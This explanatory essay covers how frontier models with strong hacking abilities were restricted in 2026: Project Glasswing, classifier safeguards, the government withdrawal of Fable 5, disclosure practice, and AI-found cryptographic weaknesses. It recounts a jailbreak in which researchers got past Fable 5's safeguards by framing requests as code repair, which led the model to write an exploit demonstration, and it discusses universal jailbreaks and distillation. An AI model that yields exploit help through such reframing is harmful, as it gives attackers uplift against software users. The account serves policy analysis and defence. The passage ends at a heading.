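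So Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

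On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. In April Anthropic had said only that such capabilities would spread before long. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies will have models of this class, and that some might release them without safeguards.

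### Releasing the model while blocking some of its uses

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to vetted partners. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting particular uses of the model instead of the whole model.

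Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. No classifier perfectly separates the dangerous from the harmless. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of which are attempts at a cyberattack. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless requests lets 10 attempts through and blocks about 1,000 harmless requests. If engineers make it more sensitive, it might let only one attempt through but block 20,000 harmless requests.

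Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately chose to let its classifier flag some harmless requests, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. This seems reasonable, because a programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

Users can sometimes get past such safeguards with unusual prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. It tries to ensure that any successful jailbreak either unlocks very little or takes a lot of work to find. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

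### How quickly another developer caught up

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on government orders | 66 |
| June 26 | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to selected partners | 80 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | 85 |
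| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | 93 |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners | 147 |
| October 6 | Anthropic opens three levels of vetted access to security professionals | 182 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, came close to Mythos Preview on some security tests in May but was far behind on others. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI found both models ahead of the trend, and a newer version of Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5.

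The next OpenAI model was closer to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the largest version as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, with about a third as many output tokens. That result is from one benchmark. When OpenAI tested the model on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. It may therefore still have been weaker than Mythos Preview at the last and hardest part of developing an exploit.

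So one rival had roughly caught up within 80 days, less than four weeks after Anthropic predicted that many would do so in 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.6 doesn't refute that prediction, which was about many companies. But the first rival to catch up matters most for whether a restriction works, because a single careless release is enough to make it ineffective.

OpenAI took precautions with its release of GPT-5.6. If a classifier flags an answer while the model is generating it, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also reviews accounts for repeated misuse, and it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The public got two models of about this class within a month of each other, both with strong safeguards.

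Anthropic has continued to release its models in pairs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September pair, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest, which vetted organisations can use for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

### The executive order and the June 12 directive

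On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

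Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step under a different law. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was cutting off all customers from both models, and later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic could withdraw it so quickly only because it had never distributed copies. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, which was meant to help them.

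The directive did not describe the government's concern in any detail. According to Anthropic, it followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The hypothetical code-repair program did almost exactly the same thing. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration.

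If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no additional help and the restriction was a false alarm, though the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials may also have worried less about this result than about what else the same jailbreak could unlock. That would have been a reasonable concern, but testers could have investigated it while vetted defenders kept access to the model.

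The administration said it wanted a quick resolution, and InfoQ (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a small group of defenders to use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

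In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first criterion, which measures uplift.

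### Is it a licensing system?

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the first case in which the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and gave the government their names. But it objected to making this the normal procedure, because such limits keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the broad release came thirteen days later.

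In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis published on October 13, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not released its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer who joined could still share models with foreign governments.

Conner made the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standards, helps decide who gets early access and influences the release date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. The Center is a liberal think tank that frequently opposes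 the administration, but Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Conner proposes a law letting presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The label seems mostly fair. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request, and Axios reported that the administration later gave it the "green light". The claim that OpenAI cooperated out of fear is weaker, because Axios's source said the company started working with officials on the release before Anthropic lost access.

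Other critics focused on how officials made the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 12 order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. In remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation for an "almost vibes-based system" of approval. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case had made a similar complaint about encryption licences. When officials decide case by case, companies cannot tell what would satisfy them. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

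### How a restriction leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a thief who copied the public version's weights from Anthropic's servers would also have the restricted version. Weights have leaked before. Stable Diffusion's leaked after 12 days, and in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but a copy was online in about a week. In those cases outsiders already had the files, whereas Glasswing's partners use the model through Anthropic's servers or a cloud provider's. The earlier leaks therefore show how quickly weights spread once outsiders have them, but they are little evidence of how hard weights are to steal.

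People can also get access without getting the weights. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, mentions reports that an unauthorised group had used Mythos despite the restrictions. If the reports are right, Anthropic could at least cut the group off, which it could not do to someone who had a copy of the weights.

Instead of breaking in, a competitor can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca answered everyday requests in much the same way as OpenAI's model. Later research found that such copies pick up a model's style more easily than its knowledge or reasoning. Writing exploits would probably be harder to copy than conversation, since it takes many steps and the copier would need examples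 of the model doing it. Because of the risk of distillation, Anthropic also has Fable 5 hand certain distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

The clearest way restricted capabilities have spread so far is independent development. Theft isn't needed to explain GPT-5.6's similar skill, because Mythos Preview's skill came from general progress in programming and reasoning, which every leading developer is pursuing. Vetting and secure servers don't slow that progress.

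A dangerous capability becomes a more serious problem when the developer publishes the model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help then, but only at the right chokepoints. The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the Amazon researchers' findings, but these were simple flaws, so this isn't evidence that Kimi could do Mythos Preview's harder work. If the NCSC's forecast is right, open models will be able to do that work by the end of 2027.

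### Marketing, proof and favoured firms

Calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt", but allows that the caution may be justified. As long as a model is ahead of its competitors, its developer loses little by holding it back temporarily. The timing of later announcements added to the suspicion of a publicity motive. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) points out that the June expansion came one day after Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public. Other critics suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone, though The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously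 compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* calls these explanations speculation.

The danger can be real even though Anthropic probably benefited from the publicity. AISI and two academic teams found that the model was unusually good at attacks. OpenAI had reason to dismiss a rival's claim, but it too reserved its least restricted security tools for vetted users.

The complaint that outsiders cannot check what the model has found is harder to answer. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, June 2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and described Anthropic's refusal to release details as a big problem. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this either without the unpublished data. The public benchmarks don't settle the question because they mostly measure how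 well models exploit known flaws.

Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some findings, so that when it releases the documents, anyone can confirm that it had them in April. The hashes prevent the company from inventing discoveries later, but outsiders can't judge the findings until the documents are released.

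According to Anthropic, by May 22 six outside security firms and, in a few cases, the company itself had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated as high or critical. About 91 percent were real, which partly answers the earlier complaint that nobody knew the model's rate of false reports. Only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. In April, Anthropic had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the model clearly did worse in the larger sample.

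Access also favoured large firms. The launch partners include several of the world's richest companies, which got a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors. Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small business benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, even without using the model itself, but Mozilla won't repair the program a local hospital wrote for its own records. Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, and by June it had approved about 200 organisations. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and since October any qualifying security team has been able to apply for access.

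### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws far faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic's May 22 update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

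Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work.

| Serious open-source flaws, as of May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Confirmed as serious so far | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic reasonably points out that many of the reports were recent, that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers make repairs without announcing them. But several maintainers were already overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If it had taken 45 days to report the first 530, reporting the rest at the same pace would take more than nine months, and OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 was seven weeks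 away.

Giving more people access to Mythos Preview would not have removed this bottleneck. Over three weeks, companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Some of these were probably minor, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. The companies were faster largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers to accept their fixes.

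Installing patches takes time too. In Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed for nearly all of that month, even if the software's maker was among the first to get the model.

Defenders therefore gained about three months before the public could use a comparable model from another company, and longer before anyone could download one without safeguards. That was enough time to fix many flaws in Firefox, and probably in the partners' other products, but it was too short for open-source projects, at least at the pace of the first weeks. Withholding Mythos Preview could not have stopped the attackers behind the rise that the NCSC saw in the autumn, because they did not need the model.

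## Disclosing a dangerous finding without spreading it

Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos Preview on its own servers, but it had to report the flaws the model found to the software's maintainers, because only they could repair them. Defenders need to know about a danger to act on it, but anything a finder tells them may also reach an attacker, who can sometimes learn something useful just from hearing that a finding exists.

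### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, are a data hazard. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, is an idea hazard because a capable group can work out the details.

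Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which drawing attention to something raises a risk even if the facts are already available. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm to find an effective one, and officials who keep expressing alarm about one of them shorten that search.

Announcing that a cipher has a weakness can prompt others to look for it, even if nobody reveals the method. Suppose a foreign spy agency would gain $50 million from breaking a cipher, and a serious attempt costs $2 million. If the agency thinks an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the average gain is $500,000, so it doesn't try. Once it hears that somebody else has succeeded, it may put its own chance at 30 percent. The average gain is then $15 million, which makes the attempt worth the cost.

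How much an announcement reveals to attackers depends on what they already believed. When someone announces that a cipher can be broken, an agency already working hard on it learns only that it shouldn't give up. The idea of hazardous information is also easy to abuse, since a company that doesn't want to discuss its product's flaws can always call the discussion hazardous.

### Deadlines and hashes

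Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise in computer security. The finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and both keep quiet until a fix is ready. Finders set deadlines because some companies would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives software makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update.

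Anthropic followed a similar procedure with the flaws Mythos Preview found. The model screened its own findings, then human reviewers checked the serious ones before the company reported them to maintainers. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it, allowing 90 days for the repair and 45 more for users to install it.

These deadlines work best when reports arrive slowly. If a volunteer needs three days to repair each flaw and receives 40 reports at once, the last repair will be ready after 120 days, a month late. Publishing on time would then expose users, but always granting extensions would make the deadline meaningless. Sorting the reports by urgency, known as triage, at least ensures that the volunteer repairs the worst flaws first.

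Anthropic published hashes of some findings so that it could later prove what it had found by April. The method, called a commitment, has three steps:

1. The finder writes a document m describing the flaw and picks a long random number r.
2. It publishes the hash c = H(r, m), where H is a public one-way hash function.
3. After the repair, it publishes r and m. Anyone can compute H(r, m) and check that the result is c.

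Nobody can practically work back from c to the document, or find a different document with the same hash. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if m were only a short sentence naming the faulty line in a program of ten million lines, an outsider could hash all ten million sentences in seconds and see which matched. A long report with unpredictable wording would be hard to guess even without the random number.

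A commitment doesn't show that the document is correct or that the flaw is serious. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of a hundred contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be true. Outsiders should therefore track how many hashes a finder has not explained.

### When publishing helps defenders more

Most security researchers think that publishing software flaws helps defenders on balance, provided that software makers get time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that we should not assume the same is true of AI research. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have obtained it. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge and can use it to find a solution. An effective solution must also exist and be easy to distribute.

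A flaw in a web browser usually meets these last two conditions, because the maker can write a fix and send it to most users within days. Many misuses of AI don't meet them. If someone publishes a better way to write fraudulent messages, the weakness is people's trust, which a software update can't fix. The framework helps identify which facts to look for, though it doesn't give a numerical answer. They resemble the facts that determine added harm, such as what attackers already have and how many organisations make repairs.

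Coordinated disclosure also requires someone to tell, but a model's ability to design a poison, unlike a browser flaw, has no obvious owner. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed that developers and outside researchers report evidence of a dangerous ability to a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond. This was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability spread.

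This seems a sensible extension of the older practice, but a central collection of dangerous findings would be an attractive target for spies. The coordinator may also want to use the findings itself, which is a serious concern if it is an intelligence agency.

### How often others find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Two studies published in 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often someone else does. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined exploits that a private group had kept secret and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used software projects' records to count flaws that more than one person had reported.

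| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | about 200 | more than 4,300 |
| Where they came from | one group's private exploits, 2002 to 2016 | records for Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL |
| What counted as rediscovery | somebody else made the flaw public | at least two people found it independently |
| Rediscovered within 90 days | under 1% | about 20% (Android only) |
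| Rediscovered within a year | 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

The numbers differ mainly because the teams studied different flaws, found by different people. The private group's skilled researchers had chosen flaws they could turn into reliable exploits, and these were probably harder to find than average. The software projects' records came from popular programs that many people were searching for flaws at the same time, some for rewards.

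Both methods can also miss rediscoveries. If a foreign agency found one of the private group's flaws and kept it secret too, Ablon and Bogart could not have counted it. In Herr and colleagues' records, people mostly stop reporting a flaw once the project repairs it, so nobody knows how many more people would have found it. Neither team could measure how often an enemy has secretly found the same flaw, which is what an agency most needs to know when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

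Even the lower rate matters to anyone with a large collection of flaws. If an agency holds 50 and each has an independent 5.7 percent chance of becoming public within a year, it should expect to lose about three, and the chance that it loses none is only 5 percent. At 20 percent, it should expect to lose ten.

These estimates come from people searching by hand or with older tools. AI has probably raised the rate, because a search that once took an expert months may now cost a few thousand dollars, and companies that train similar models on similar data will probably find many of the same flaws.

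### Differential cryptanalysis and EternalBlue

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its designers discovered a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the cipher's user to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

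Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. The NSA also knew of the method and asked IBM not to explain the choice, because an explanation would have revealed the method and weakened America's lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the method independently and published it in 1990. Their later attack on the full cipher needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, which made the attack almost useless in practice.

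The secret therefore lasted about 16 years, and DES protected its users throughout without their knowing why. Designers of other ciphers lacked that protection, and Biham and Shamir's method easily broke FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese team published in 1987. The secrecy also led many people to suspect, wrongly as far as anyone knows, that the NSA had hidden a back door in the unexplained tables.

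EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to lock hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack in June also used it and did about $10 billion of damage, by the US government's estimate.

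IBM could strengthen DES before anyone used it, so keeping that secret did not make DES's users less secure. The NSA could keep EternalBlue useful only by leaving the flaw it exploited unpatched on everyone's Windows computers. Each time the agency used its tools, it also gave its victims a chance to study them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of related NSA tools at least a year before the leak, perhaps after capturing them from network traffic.

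Theft or use in the field can end a secret well before a rival discovers it independently. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and these two are famous partly because their secrets came out. Historians know less about the secrets that agencies have kept.

### Why a mathematical weakness has no simple patch

A flaw like the one behind EternalBlue is a mistake in a particular program, but a weakness in a cipher's mathematics affects every program that uses the cipher, even those written without mistakes.

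Elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, is an example. It uses a set of points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number k, adds a public starting point P to itself k times, and publishes the result:

Q = kP

Computers can work out Q from k quickly, but the best published general method of recovering k from Q takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. For a 256-bit curve that is about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years.

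If somebody found a shortcut that reduced the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. If the shortcut reduced the exponent for a 384-bit curve by the same proportion, from 192 to 120, the machine would still need about 40 billion years. A larger curve could therefore be a good temporary defence against one weakness but useless against another, and defenders cannot tell which without knowing something about the attack.

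Replacing the cipher is slow because both ends of a conversation have to support the new one. Some equipment also keeps the protections it was built with for its whole working life, according to Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026). The US government had already begun a replacement because of a different threat, quantum computers. A large enough one, if anyone builds it, could break elliptic curves and the older RSA system. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses mathematical problems that should withstand quantum computers. A June 2026 order requires agencies to convert their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on how the systems are used, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

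Replacement also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If messages must stay secret for x years, replacement takes y years and attackers will be able to read the old cipher in z years, some messages will be exposed whenever

x + y > z

The inequality also shows when a warning is worthwhile despite helping attackers. If x is 5 years, y is 4 and z is 7, messages from the last two years before the replacement will be exposed. If a public warning cuts the replacement time to 1.5 years but also helps attackers succeed a year sooner, only half a year's messages will be exposed. The warning helps here because it speeds up the defence more than the attack, but it would only help attackers if defenders ignored it.

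### From RSA-1024 to the NSA's warning

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) that one gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring many keys at once, which means splitting each key's large number into the two primes that produced it. Publishing was a fairly easy choice because, under American standards, government users were supposed to stop relying on keys of this size by the end of 2013. A solution was already available to anyone still using them, and the findings gave them a new reason to adopt it.

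On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The security of lattice cryptography rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards depend on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack that would run on a quantum computer.

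The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. Such an attack can still be infeasible at practical sizes. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. The new attack is faster only above a size of about 6,400, where both are infeasible. But if somebody reduced the 10 in the formula to 1, the new attack would take only 2^100 steps at n = 1,024.

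The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, judged that Anthropic's real result did not break either standard. Sabin reports that the panel thought the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems. Anthropic had published the whole method, which seems not to have harmed defenders. They also learned that a strong model had searched for weaknesses in the new standards and found nothing usable.

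The public learned of a different discovery two days later, on December 2, when the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency named neither the companies nor the systems. Officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That evening eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the NSA's call.

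### What readers made of the warning

Experts immediately began searching the NSA's wording for clues. The agency had told organisations to look for older algorithms in their systems, particularly elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Within hours, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because AI companies had made the discovery, he also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

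Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the agency would probably have listed them even without a new attack. This is a good objection, and the wording alone can't settle the matter. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the *Financial Times* for the view that RSA was not.

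If Valsorda is right, the NSA told attackers roughly where to look, and one expert needed only an evening to work it out. Prince's broader advice reveals less, since it covers nearly all the public-key cryptography in common use, but it doesn't help an organisation decide what to replace first. The vagueness also led people to interpret the warning differently. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that some took it to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

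The warning prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to stronger encryption, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in value.

Wang suspects that the discovery may not be new to the NSA. In 2015 the agency dropped the curve P-256 from its recommendations without fully explaining why, and some cryptographers wondered whether it knew of an attack. If it did, AI models have now exposed an eleven-year secret, much as Biham and Shamir exposed an older one. There is some evidence against this suspicion. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying that the discovery "is new" and "is valid". But Whitehouse could have said this honestly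 without knowing everything the NSA knew in 2015.

### The joint statement and the reported pause

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI resolved some of the speculation in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that internet users rely on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

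The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

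They did not mention a pause in research, but several news organisations had reported one. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a November 30 story in *The Information* reporting that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen reportedly feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had requested a pause and had sent the request to Anthropic as well.

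On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but told officials that they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them paused.

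Reuters' two anonymous sources went further, saying that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request and that the agency was considering permanent rules. Under those rules, people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies might need security clearances, the NSA might see important findings first, and commercial users might lose some ability to search for weaknesses. These would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the export rules of the 1990s.

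On December 8 the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). This does not amount to denying that it asked for a pause, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026), the agency did not say whether it had asked for one.

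| Claim | Status on December 8, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Confirmed | Anthropic, OpenAI, the NSA and the NCSC |
| The new post-quantum standards are unaffected | Stated by the finders | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The weaknesses are in 256-bit elliptic curves | Inferred, and disputed | Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Reported only | VandeHei |
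| The NSA asked for a pause | Reported by several outlets, neither confirmed nor clearly denied | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic paused in October and Google in November | Reported only | Reuters' sources, just one of them for Anthropic's date |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look at findings | Reported only | Reuters' two sources |

The reported request is probably real. Several news organisations described it separately, though they may have shared sources. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The details of the proposed rules are much less certain, and Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements.

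### Should the research stop?

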